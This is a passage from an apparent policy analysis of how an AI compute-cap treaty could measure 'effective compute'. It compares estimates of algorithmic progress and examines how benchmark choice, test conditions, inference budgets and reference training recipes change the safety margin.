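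The estimate is very sensitive to k. With the yearly gain fixed at 0.297, a k of 0.20 gives a factor of 4 and a k of 0.12 gives 12. The sensitivity is even greater when the yearly gain isn't fixed, because it also depends on k. Recipe quality is the capability left after subtracting k·ln(F), and frontier training runs grew over the period. With a smaller k, less is subtracted for that growth, so more of the improvement counts as better recipes. When Ho and colleagues redo the calculation with each model family's own k, they get 5 for LLaMA, 4 for LLaMA 2 and 20 for LLaMA 3.1. The confidence intervals range from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

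They trust the LLaMA 3.1 slope less than the others, but they found no reason to exclude it. In any case, four models are few data points for fitting a line.

The same data give other answers under other methods:

- Following the models with the best recipes at each date, and not the most capable ones, gives 9 times a year, with a range of 3 to 40.
- Estimating k from all models with known compute gives 2.7 at the frontier of capability. This k is probably too high, because later models tend to have both more compute and better recipes. That is Whitfill's problem again.
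- A regression of capability on compute and date gives 20.
- Sorting models into narrow bands of capability, and tracking the least compute needed in each band, gives anything from 2 to 400, with a median of 10.

One pair of models shows how fragile the last method is. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. The difference reflects two companies using different training recipes, but treating it as a trend would imply a fivefold gain every month, or over 200 million times a year.

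Unlike the regression on loss, the index assigns a recipe quality to each model, so it can be used to estimate effective compute for individual models. The ratio of two models' effective compute is e^(d/k), where d is the difference in their capability scores and k is the slope. GPT-5 scores 1.05 units above GPT-4, so with the average slope it has about 520 times as much effective compute. The same scores give a ratio of 190 with the LLaMA 2 slope and 6,300 with the LLaMA 3.1 slope. A hundredfold margin would be a gap of 0.77 units with the average slope, 0.92 with the LLaMA 2 slope, and 0.55 with the LLaMA 3.1 slope.

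Applying a slope from the LLaMA models to GPT-5 is also complicated because every model that advanced the frontier of the index after October 2024 was a reasoning model, and the LLaMA models were not. Their slope describes how more compute improved models built with an older kind of recipe. A reference recipe is meant to provide such a slope, but applying it to GPT-5 means extrapolating to a level of capability that no model built with the older recipe came near.

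### Catching up with models that already exist

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post from December 2025, separates progress at the frontier from catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that someone has already reached. The analysis groups models by capability and fits a trend to the compute used in each group. Despite the title, the median trend is a 16-fold reduction per year, which halves the compute needed every 2.9 months. The author expects a reduction of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

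One reader, commenting under the full text of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, argues that the estimate is too high because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks, test questions leak into the training data over time, and later models are more likely to have had reasoning training. The author accepts the first two points as limitations. He or she replies to the third that reasoning training is as much an algorithmic advance as the transformer was, although a model that thinks longer may be using inference compute in place of training compute.

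The rate that applies to a margin depends on where the danger level is. A cap of 10^24 FLOP, as in MIRI's draft treaty, is below the training compute of many existing models. A developer under that cap can study those models, use their published methods and train on their outputs, so catch-up progress is the right measure of how soon it will match them. But the margin is meant to protect against a capability that nobody has reached. As long as the treaty holds, there is no dangerous model to copy, so a catch-up rate of 16 or 20 probably overstates how fast the margin shrinks.

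### Comparing the estimates

The table converts each result to a yearly factor and shows how long a hundredfold margin in raw FLOP would last at that rate.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly factor | Life of a hundredfold margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, images | Compute saved in reaching AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7 | 9 years |
| Hernandez and Brown, translation | Compute saved in matching a 2014 system | 4 | 3.4 years |
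| Epoch AI, images | Average shift of the curve across a hundred networks | 2.5 | 5 years |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Average shift in loss, pre-training only | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3) | 4.7 years (2.5 to 7.9) |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | Rise in recipe quality on a capability index | 6 (1 to 50) | 2.6 years (1.2 to no limit) |
| Ho and colleagues, best recipes | The same, for the most efficient models at each date | 9 (3 to 40) | 2.1 years (1.2 to 4.2) |
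| MIRI, median trend | Compute saved in matching an existing capability | 16 | 1.7 years |
| MIRI, forecast for one year | The same | 20 (2 to 200) | 1.5 years (0.9 to 6.6) |

Some of the spread comes from differences in what the estimates measure. Image recognition and translation are different tasks and need not progress at the same speed. The 2.7 for language models covers only pre-training, the 6 from the capability index also includes whatever post-training and longer reasoning add to the scores, and the 16 is for catching up. Negotiators can settle these differences by choosing what to measure.

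Different definitions can also hide disagreement between estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, lists three similar estimates: the eight-month halving time from the regression on loss, a guess of about 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and a figure of about 3 times a year that Gundlach and co-authors derived from the falling prices of open models. But Gundlach and co-authors adjusted for cheaper hardware to estimate how much less computation it takes to use, rather than train, a model of a given quality, so their agreement with the regression may be a coincidence.

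Estimates would still differ even if everyone agreed on a definition. Ho and colleagues get frontier rates from 2.7 to 20 with one index and one collection of models, depending only on how they separate the effect of compute from that of better recipes. Whitfill's objection concerns the same separation. Epoch AI reviewed the evidence and concluded that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

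Epoch AI suggests that most of the measured progress might come from better training data rather than new algorithms, which would help explain why controlled experiments find such modest gains. Sanderson and colleagues trained every version of their model on the same text, so their method couldn't have detected an improvement in data. The regression on loss includes improvements in data but can't separate them from better use of the same data. Gundlach and colleagues left data selection out of their reconstruction of past progress because they considered the published estimate, at most a threefold gain, highly uncertain.

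A training recipe includes its data, so the performance method counts better data as a gain in effective compute, whatever data's share of the total gain. The coefficient method would handle better data less well, because nobody has a reliable factor for cleaner text, and a developer could keep improving its text without adopting any technique on the list.

The performance method doesn't need yearly rates, but the size of the margin still depends on the slope. The slope's estimated range of 0.12 to 0.20 comes from twelve models that Meta built for other purposes. A treaty body could measure the slope far more precisely by training models of ten or fifteen sizes with its own reference recipe, at least up to the largest size it trained.

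## How much does the figure depend on the benchmark and the test conditions?

Two treaty bodies could train identical reference models and still disagree about a developer's effective compute if they measured performance differently. The main choices are loss, a single benchmark, or several benchmarks combined into one score. Each gives the reference recipe a different curve of performance against training compute, so a model with an effective compute of 10^24 FLOP on one curve can have a much higher figure on another.

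### Loss

Loss is the easiest measure to work with because it falls smoothly as compute grows, and an inspector can calculate it from a test text without writing prompts or marking answers. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) compared transformer designs by the compute they needed, and the multipliers fluctuated more when calculated from benchmark accuracy than from loss. The researchers also trained models on two collections of web text, one of them filtered for educational value. They estimated a separate irreducible loss for each collection and used benchmarks to compare the two. They project that models trained on the unfiltered text would need 1.5 to 1.6 times as much compute as those trained on the filtered text to match GPT-3's benchmark scores.

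Low loss matters here only as an indirect sign of risk. *Training Compute Thresholds* says that compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but that each correlation is imperfect. On some tasks, performance fell as models grew, though still larger models reversed part of the decline. Heim and Koessler conclude that effective compute based on loss is about as good a guide to risk as raw training compute, though it appears to be a better one.

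Experiments differ on how well loss predicts benchmark scores. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on repeated or paraphrased text. On every benchmark, models with the same loss got about the same score. *SMELT* (2026) tested an architecture that passes text through some of its layers more than once. It fitted a curve from loss to score on 96 baseline models, then used the curve to predict the new models' scores. The new models scored higher than predicted on average, and by more at larger scales. A multiplier based on loss would have understated what they could do, which is the unsafe direction of error for a cap.

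The two results may differ because one team varied the training text and the other changed the architecture. A treaty would have to account for both kinds of change.

Loss also depends on the test text. Davidson and colleagues looked at a technique that lets a model retrieve similar passages from a database while it predicts text. On Wikipedia articles, the technique gave the same benefit as multiplying training compute by more than 43. On general web text the equivalent multiplier was 8 to 17, and on a third collection the technique gave almost no benefit.

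### One model, several multipliers

Benchmarks are closer to what people care about, but their results differ even more. The table shows how widely the gain from a single technique varied in the results that Davidson and colleagues collected. All the techniques apply after the main training run, and all the models date from 2023 or earlier.

| Technique | Among the smallest gains | Among the largest gains |
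|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (calculator, search engine and other tools) | None, on translation | Above 20, on facts, maths and dates |
| Solved examples in the prompt | About 2, on everyday physics | Above 26, on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests |
| Minerva (further training on scientific papers) | 5, on GSM8k and on science questions | 1,700, on MATH |
| InstructGPT (training to follow instructions) | None, on many language tests | Above 3,900, on human ratings of its answers |

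The largest figures need some discounting. The 3,900 figure comes from a test that favors InstructGPT, which was trained directly to do well in human ratings. The 1,700 figure assumes that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, and Davidson and colleagues say that some estimates made this way look implausibly high. A figure can also be huge because extra training compute barely raises scores on the test used. Inventors tend to report the benchmarks on which their inventions do well.

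The Minerva result does not depend on the straight line, however. Minerva is Google's PaLM model with further training on papers whose mathematical notation was preserved when the text was cleaned. PaLM came in several sizes, so it can serve as a reference family. Training took about 3.7×10^22 FLOP for the 8-billion-parameter version and about 2.5×10^24 FLOP for the 540-billion version. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the smallest Minerva beat the largest PaLM, so its effective compute was above 2.5×10^24 FLOP. On GSM8k, a set of primary-school word problems, its gain was fivefold, which puts its effective compute at about 1.9×10^23 FLOP.

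MATH and GSM8k are both maths tests, but this model's compute gain is at least thirteen times as large on MATH. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP with PaLM as the reference recipe, the model would violate the treaty on MATH but have room for a fivefold increase in effective compute on GSM8k. The GSM8k gain of 5 comes from a fitted line. A direct comparison of larger models puts it below 9, and even a gain of 9 would leave a gap of more than sevenfold. The gap may be somewhat overstated, because the largest PaLM model was trained on too little text for its size and was weaker than expected for its compute.

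Ho and Berg (2025) made similar estimates for reasoning models in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. They fitted an S-shaped curve of score against pre-training compute for OpenAI's GPT series, and used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it would have needed about 9 times as much. They also used MATH and Mock AIME, a practice version of the American mathematics competition, and did the same for Anthropic's Claude models. The estimates range from 1 to 100 times as much compute, centred on about 10 times, though the reasoning models probably used less than 20 per cent more training compute.

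Each curve is based on only a few models, some of which may have been trained on the benchmark questions. The ordinary model that each reasoning model was developed from is also a guess. These guesses affect all the benchmarks alike, so comparing benchmarks is still informative. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, allowed 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of thinking per question, gained four times as much on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond.

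Suppose the gains were 5 on GPQA Diamond and 20 on Mock AIME, so that their geometric mean matched the overall estimate of 10. A model trained with 2×10^23 FLOP of raw compute would then have an effective compute of 10^24 on GPQA Diamond and 4×10^24 on Mock AIME. If the cap is 10^24 and danger begins at 10^25, the model would appear to be ten times below the danger level on GPQA Diamond but only 2.5 times below it on Mock AIME. Measuring with Mock AIME instead of GPQA Diamond would therefore reduce the margin by 60 per cent on a logarithmic scale.

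Including other tests would widen the gap. Reasoning models barely improved on GeoBench, which tests how well a model can tell where a photograph was taken, or on a test of creative writing. With a gain of 1 on GeoBench and 20 on Mock AIME, the gap is twentyfold, twice the tenfold margin. Ho and Berg found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks they checked, and improvements of more than five percentage points on most of the rest. They suspect that maths benefits most because a computer can check the answers, which makes it easy to train on, but they stress that it's hard to predict how much reasoning will help on a given test.

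Benchmarks with few questions give noisy scores. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) screened eleven benchmarks before using them to compare models, and rejected three. One was COPA, a test of cause and effect. Its scores rose with compute, but it has only 100 questions, which gives each score a standard error of 4.8 points, against 2 at most for the other tests. In an average over nine benchmarks, COPA alone would have contributed about two-thirds of the variance. On GPQA Diamond, o1-high's 29-point lead over GPT-4o corresponded to a factor of roughly nine in effective compute. On a test where scores rise with effective compute at that rate, an error of 4.8 points shifts the estimate of effective compute by a factor of 1.4, and an error twice as large shifts it by a factor of 2.

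The figure also depends on how steep the curve is. Many benchmarks mark answers only as right or wrong, and *Training Compute Thresholds* points out that this can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. If problems take ten steps each, a model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time solves 11 per cent of them, while a model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time solves 60 per cent.

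Heim and Koessler count these jumps as a drawback, which they are for forecasting. But a steep curve is useful for enforcing a cap if the steep part is at the cap, because small differences in effective compute then produce large differences in score. Epoch AI notes that a benchmark with a steep curve is likely to saturate quickly, while one with a shallower curve can distinguish models over a wider range of capability. The best benchmark for checking compliance would therefore be a poor one for estimating how far away dangerous capabilities are.

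### Baskets

Using a basket of benchmarks reduces some of these problems because random errors partly cancel, one faulty test does less harm, and the combined score can keep rising after the easiest tests have reached their ceilings. Heim and Koessler imagine that, with a standard basket, effective compute could become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance.

The idea depends on benchmark scores rising together, and they mostly do. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham found the weighted sum of scores that explains the most variation between models. It explained about half, and its weights on the main benchmarks were positive and fairly even.

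Both results probably make the basket look more reliable than it is. As Epoch acknowledges, models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test, but a treaty would require comparing models clustered just below the cap. Burnham also filled in missing scores using those of similar models, which may make the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

The next-largest pattern Burnham found, which he calls borderline significant, combines high scores on agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, with low scores on video, visual physics and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems. A colleague who saw the weights immediately identified the pattern as Claude, and Claude models take the top five places on it.

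The capability index built by Ho and colleagues fails in a similar way. On average, it explains 71 per cent of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results. But on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores higher than the index predicts and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scores lower. On GeoBench, several Claude models score lower than predicted and Gemini models score higher. Two models with the same index value, and therefore the same effective compute, can differ considerably in programming ability.

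How much the choice of benchmarks matters depends on why scores rise together. Burnham describes two possible explanations: either a single underlying ability drives performance on everything, or abilities are separate and rise together only because developers invest in improving all of them at once. If there is one ability, almost any decent basket of benchmarks will detect a model that is becoming dangerous, even if none of the tests are about weapons or AI research. If abilities are separate, a developer can improve a skill that the basket leaves out without changing the score.

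Burnham reads the Claude pattern as weak evidence for separate abilities. Research hasn't settled the question. *ADELE technical blog* cites one study that found a single factor behind language models' scores and another that found three. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the index's single number with four skill axes.

Averaging can also hide a dangerous skill even if the basket includes a test for it. Suppose one of ten equally weighted tests covers AI research, and a model is at a hundred times the cap on that test and exactly at the cap on the other nine. Averaged in orders of magnitude, its effective compute is only 1.6 times the cap. If the developer trimmed the training run just enough to bring the average down to the cap, the model would comply but still be at about 63 times the cap in AI research.

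A treaty could apply the cap to each test separately. That would catch this model, but it would also ban Minerva because of its high score in competition maths. The highest of ten noisy scores will also often be too high by chance.

The figure also depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty doubles its weight in their index, even though the questions are the same. In the example with the two reasoning gains, the model had an effective compute of 10^24 on GPQA Diamond and 4×10^24 on Mock AIME. Weighting the two equally, again in orders of magnitude, gives an average of 2×10^24 and a margin of 5. Mock AIME covers two years, 2024 and 2025. If the treaty body counted each year as its own benchmark, the average would rise to 2.5×10^24 and the margin would drop to 4.

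Epoch already counts FrontierMath as two benchmarks, with good reason in that case, because its top tier is much harder than the rest. The set of benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index also changes. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced that seven more would be added. Each addition can shift the estimates for existing models. Researchers can tolerate such shifts, but under a treaty they could suddenly make a legal model illegal.

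### Prompts, tools and thinking time

Ho and colleagues write that a model's score can change a great deal with the prompt, the amount of inference compute and the scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work). Heim and Koessler raise the same problem for effective compute, since there is no agreement on which prompting techniques a test should allow.

Inspectors could remove part of the problem by testing the reference models under the same conditions as the developer's model. A solved example in the prompt, for instance, would then help both, though not necessarily equally. Davidson and colleagues note that larger models often benefit more from such techniques. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that repeated submissions raised scores on all five of its main benchmarks, that the benefit of extra inference compute varied widely between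 benchmarks, and that recent models seem to make better use of it than earlier ones. If so, a new model's lead over an old reference model will grow as inspectors allow more inference compute, and its effective compute will depend partly on how much they allow.

For the Claude models, Ho and Berg estimate that reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally to the gain. Each would then account for a factor of about three in a tenfold gain, so inspectors who didn't allow extended thinking would have measured a gain of about threefold. With extended thinking, the model wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens.

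AlphaCode, an older programming system from DeepMind, is a more extreme case. It writes many candidate programs for each problem and picks a few to submit. Davidson and colleagues found that a small version writing a million candidates per problem beat a large version writing a thousand, although the large version took about 100 times as much compute to train.

A low allowance is therefore risky. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* warns that tests with a fixed budget may understate progress most on tasks that reward search, checking and repeated attempts. Hacking and research are presumably among those tasks. Even when scores have stopped rising, a larger budget or a different scaffold might raise them again.

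Test conditions may also affect whether progress appears to be speeding up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three measures but none on an index derived from WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark that allows five submissions and no outside tools. Epoch suggests these restrictions as one possible explanation. It also notes that it has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

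A model's score also depends on how it was prepared for the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025), distinguish between leaking the questions into the training data, which is cheating, and training on material of the same kind, which is not. One model can beat another because it has had more practice, so they propose fine-tuning every model on the same practice material before the test. Under a cap, where a high score is unwelcome, a developer would have a reason to leave the practice out. Giving every model the same practice would remove some of the advantage of doing so.

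### Gains after the inspection

A model's raw training compute is fixed once training ends, but its effective compute can keep rising. Davidson and colleagues found that the fine-tuning needed for a new technique typically took less than 1 per cent of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01 per cent. Better prompts and scaffolds need no training. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, which makes Anthropic's Claude a much more capable programmer by connecting it to outside tools and databases. A model could pass its inspection at 10^24 FLOP of effective compute and reach several times that a year later, even if its weights hadn't changed.

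Heim and Koessler propose a buffer of "an order of magnitude or so" for future improvements of this kind. Their buffer was meant for raw FLOP thresholds that decide which models need closer scrutiny, but a cap in effective compute would need one for the same reason. They didn't expect post-training to let a model catch up with others trained on orders of magnitude more compute, at least for the foreseeable future.

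That was in 2024, before OpenAI released o1. Ho and Berg's central estimate of the gain from reasoning would use up the tenfold buffer, and their upper estimate, a factor of 100, is ten times the buffer. Their starting point, GPT-4o, had already been through ordinary post-training, so the reasoning gain came on top of that. A tenfold buffer looks too small for maths, and perhaps about right for a broad basket of benchmarks. It would use up all of a tenfold safety margin. If the margin were hundredfold, it would leave a factor of ten to cover the choice of test, errors in the curve and uncertainty about where danger begins.

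Developers can also build the buffer into the test. Davidson and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 safety policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10 per cent of the time, and a danger threshold as reached if the model passed half the tasks. They add that developers may need a smaller buffer if they monitor how customers use a model and can cut off risky uses. These controls won't help with a model that anyone can download.

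### How long a benchmark lasts

Ho and colleagues say that most AI benchmarks saturate within years or even months. They expect that o1-high and o3-high would both do so well on WinoGrande, the common-sense test that anchors their scale, that their scores would be too close to distinguish them. A much harder test can fail to distinguish weaker models. GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable. The smaller models in a reference family could likewise all score zero on a test hard enough not to saturate soon.

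A benchmark can also be faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, the 27.6 per cent of the set that models often failed. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4 per cent of those 138 had faulty checks that reject correct solutions. These roughly 82 problems make up about a sixth of the whole benchmark. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

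Faulty checks lower the scores of the reference models and the developer's model alike, so they distort estimates of effective compute little in the middle of the range, but they can make the curve flatten well short of 100 per cent. Leaked answers, by contrast, help only the models trained after the leak, so a developer who had accidentally trained on them would appear to have more effective compute than she had.

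Benchmark saturation would be less of a problem for a working treaty than it is for researchers. Benchmarks saturate because models keep improving, and a cap on effective compute stops permitted models from improving on the measured skill. If the reference recipe scores 50 per cent at the cap, the best legal models will also score 50 per cent for as long as the treaty holds. A benchmark with little room for scores higher than those reached at the cap could therefore still be used for compliance checks, although it would become less useful if its questions leaked.

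A worn-out test is easy to replace if the treaty body has kept its reference models, because it can run them on the new questions and publish a new limit. But the new test would have to measure the same skills as the old one. If the two differed as much as GPQA Diamond and Mock AIME do for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model exactly at the cap on the old test could be at four times the cap on the new one.

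## How much does it depend on the reference recipe and the scale of training?

The choice of reference recipe matters mainly because some recipes gain more from extra compute than others, so the multiplier between two recipes can grow with the size of the run. If the multiplier were the same at every scale, a weaker reference would multiply every effective-compute figure by the same number, including the cap and the danger level, without changing the margin between them. Most of the evidence for this scale dependence comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency that the regression on loss had implied for the years up to 2023. In small models, they could find less than a hundredfold gain.

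### Old and new recipes at several sizes

The first experiments were ablations, which put one old component back into a modern model and measure how much more compute it then needs. The test model had 3.6 million parameters, and the target was a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every altered version could reach. Moving the normalisation step had the largest effect, multiplying the compute needed by 1.87. Going back to SGD, an older and simpler optimiser, multiplied it by 1.67, and changing the schedule of learning rates raised it by less than 5 per cent. Even with the step from the LSTM to the transformer, and with published estimates for better data, better tokenisers and a design called mixture of experts, the total came to a factor of about 76, which left a factor of 290 to explain.

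They suspected that some gains grow with scale, and tested this by training LSTMs and transformers at many sizes. An LSTM (long short-term memory) reads text one unit at a time and carries what it has read in a memory of fixed size. A transformer compares each unit directly with all the earlier ones in its window. They trained both on the same web text with the same tokeniser, and searched for good learning rates separately for each. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. These models are tiny, since Reflection AI's trial models gave little useful signal below about 17 times the size of the largest one.

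The transformer's reducible loss fell in proportion to C^(−0.093), where C is training compute, and the LSTM's in proportion to C^(−0.067). Because the transformer's loss falls faster, its advantage, measured as how many times more compute an LSTM needs to reach the same loss, grows with scale. The advantage was 7.9 at a loss of 5.3, which a transformer reaches with about 10^15 FLOP, and 29 at a stricter threshold. Extrapolating to the compute levels of 2017, when the transformer appeared, gives about 77. The two exponents imply that each tenfold increase in a transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. The fitted curves cross at roughly 10^13 FLOP, below which the LSTM would be the better choice. Sanderson and colleagues cite earlier work that found LSTMs more efficient at small scale.

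The effect of how developers split compute between model size and training text also depends on scale. The rule that Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020 puts most of any extra compute into a bigger model, while the rule from the 2022 Chinchilla study divides it almost evenly between model and text. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute the newer rule saves by putting both rules into the Chinchilla study's fitted formula, without training any models to compare them.

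They then extrapolated everything to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023. Moving from the LSTM to a transformer with the 2020 split gives a factor of 352, the better split gives 3.7, and all the improvements with a constant effect together give 2.6. Multiplied together, these give about 3,360, which is 6.5 times short of 22,000. They suggest that better data, tokenisers, small innovations they didn't test or an error in the exponents could account for the rest. At 10^16 FLOP, the same years of progress could give only about a 20-fold gain, less than Moore's law would give for hardware over a decade.

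### Fast progress or none, for the same models

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a simple example of how the reference recipe and the scale of training affect measured progress. Suppose transformers are N times as efficient as LSTMs at the model sizes of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at those of 2025. Even if nobody improved the transformer recipe in between, algorithmic efficiency measured against LSTMs would rise tenfold over seven years, or almost 40 per cent a year.

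Gundlach and colleagues make the same comparison with a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The multiplier relative to LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year. With the measured exponents, increasing compute about 3.5-fold a year is enough to produce that growth without any new ideas. The multiplier relative to dense transformers, which use all their parameters on every unit of text, stays at 2 because they assumed a constant factor for mixture of experts, taken from other people's work.

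A cap stops compute from growing, and so stops this kind of progress. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, applies this point to MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP. Using an earlier version of the figures, it compares a 21,400-fold gain between 2017 and 2025 with a 155-fold gain if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. The doubling time would have been about 13 months instead of about 7. Forethought concludes that a hard cap would hold up better than the usual estimates suggest, and that a ban on algorithmic research would be less necessary.

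That argument seems right in direction, but the 13-month figure isn't a forecast for a treaty. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to the transformer, which developers have already made. A developer under a cap of 10^24 can also use a million times as much compute as the comparison allows.

### What a steeper curve does to a margin

The margin depends only on the two exponents. Suppose the reference recipe's reducible loss is a·E^(−r) when it uses E FLOP, and the recipe that developers now use has a reducible loss of b·C^(−m) with C FLOP. Both have the same irreducible loss. The treaty sets the danger level at ten times the cap, in reference units. Between the cap and the danger level, reducible loss therefore falls to 10^(−r) of its former value. A developer who is at the cap and multiplies her raw compute by k lowers hers to k^(−m) of its former value. She reaches the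 danger level when the two are equal, which happens at

k = 10^(r/m)

The constants a and b have dropped out, so a constant gain, however large, leaves the margin alone.

With an LSTM as the reference and a modern transformer as the current recipe, r is about 0.07 and m is 0.093, so k is about 5.7. The treaty's margin would nominally be tenfold, but a developer who secretly trained with 5.7 times her permitted compute would use up all of it. To get a factor of ten in raw FLOP, states would have to set the treaty's margin at 10^(m/r), or about 21. These numbers are illustrative, because the exponents come from very small models and nobody would choose an LSTM as the reference today.

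The formula assumes power laws, but a more general version doesn't. If f is the multiplier between the two recipes as a function of the reference recipe's compute, then the margin in raw FLOP is the margin in reference units times f(cap)/f(danger). If the multiplier doubles between the cap and the danger level, the margin in raw FLOP is half the margin in reference units.

| Reference recipe | Current recipe | Tenfold margin, in current raw FLOP | Hundredfold margin, in current raw FLOP |
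|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, exponent rounded to 0.07 | Modern transformer, 0.093 | 5.7 | 32 |
| LSTM, exponent as measured, 0.067 | Modern transformer, 0.093 | 5.3 | 28 |
| 2017-style transformer, 0.089 | Modern transformer, 0.093 | 9.1 | 82 |
| Transformer with the 2020 split, cap at 10^24 | The same with the 2022 split | 3.8 | 14 |

The last row uses Gundlach and colleagues' formula for the two splitting rules, in which the multiplier is about 18 at 10^24 FLOP, 47 at 10^25 and 130 at 10^26. The reference and current recipes have the same architecture, optimiser and data. They differ only in how they divide compute between model and text, but that difference shrinks a hundredfold margin to fourteenfold. Everyone in the field followed something like the 2020 rule for about two years, so a treaty body could easily have made the mistake of using it in the reference recipe.

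A multiplier can also shrink with scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, claims that filtering the training text helps small models, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. If the reference used unfiltered text and developers filtered theirs, the real margin would be larger than the treaty's figure.

### How firm the exponents are

Anson Ho, who led the regression that produced the 22,000 figure, makes the most pointed criticism of the extrapolation in a piece published by Epoch AI. He accepts that dependence on scale is part of the explanation, but objects that the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17 FLOP and that the paper extrapolates "heroically" from there over about five orders of magnitude. The dependence on scale could be different at larger scales. He also points out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training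 compute, which better data explains more easily than a steeper curve.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much an error in the exponents would change their estimate. If the gap between the two exponents is 25 per cent smaller or larger, and the curves still pass through the measured losses at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain by 2023 could be anything from 485 to 35,860. They gave a figure of 6,930 in their 2026 abstract for ICML, a machine-learning conference, and the current version gives half that.

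The margin is much less sensitive to an error in the slope than the total is. The same 25 per cent error changes the 5.3 in the table to between 4.5 and 6.2. A margin compares two points only an order of magnitude or two apart, whereas the error in the total accumulates from 10^16 to 10^22.

Poor tuning could also have produced part of the gap. Researchers have spent years working out how to scale transformers, but the team found very little published on scaling LSTMs, so better settings at each size might have given the LSTM a steeper curve. But in the team's tests, a two-layer LSTM did worse than the one-layer version at every size, and dropout, which was standard in older LSTM recipes, made the loss worse. The gap may also be specific to the old design. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a modern descendant of the LSTM is competitive with transformers. "LSTM" is therefore not precise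 enough to identify a reference recipe.

Others doubt that the paper's list of innovations is complete. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* questions how an earlier version of the paper could explain the whole historical gain while leaving out the techniques that let models handle long documents. The revised total leaves some room for them. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reader's reply to that essay, objects that the paper tests only six of the more than 40 innovations the field has produced, and says that a newer optimiser, Muon, is worth a factor of two by itself. (The reader adds that Claude wrote most of the reply, with many corrections.) Someone from the paper's side answered that it covers only 2012 to 2023 and that Muon and the others came later. That is a fair defence of a historical study, but a treaty would have to deal with the recipes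 developers use now.

### Why a table of factors goes wrong

The coefficient method multiplies agreed factors, which overstates combined gains even in small models. It predicts a gain of 21.7 times for the whole step from the LSTM to the modern transformer, but the measured gain is 7.9 times. Gundlach and colleagues compare an ablation to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would run worse there than in the Model T because nothing around it fits, so the test exaggerates the modern engine's contribution. Some techniques also help only one kind of model. The Adam optimiser makes transformers more efficient, but most of the best LSTMs used a different optimiser.

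Dependence on scale adds an error in the other direction. If the table listed a factor of 21.7 for the whole package, it would be almost three times too high at 10^15 FLOP. If the extrapolation holds, the architecture alone is worth a factor of 352 at 1.3×10^22 FLOP, so the table would be at least 16 times too low there. The second error is the dangerous one, and there is no reason to expect the first to cancel it at the scale of the cap.

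Larger experiments show a similar shortfall when gains are combined. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one public model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored the results on ten fairly easy tests. Switching from the oldest to the newest model recipe cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7, and switching from the oldest to the newest text cut it by a factor of 12. Multiplying these gives a factor of 44, but their figure for changing both at once is a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years.

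Patel and Han nevertheless describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a model effect to a data effect explains 88 per cent of the variation in test scores. Both findings can be true, since effects that add in test points need not multiply in FLOP when the FLOP needed for each extra point changes along the curve.

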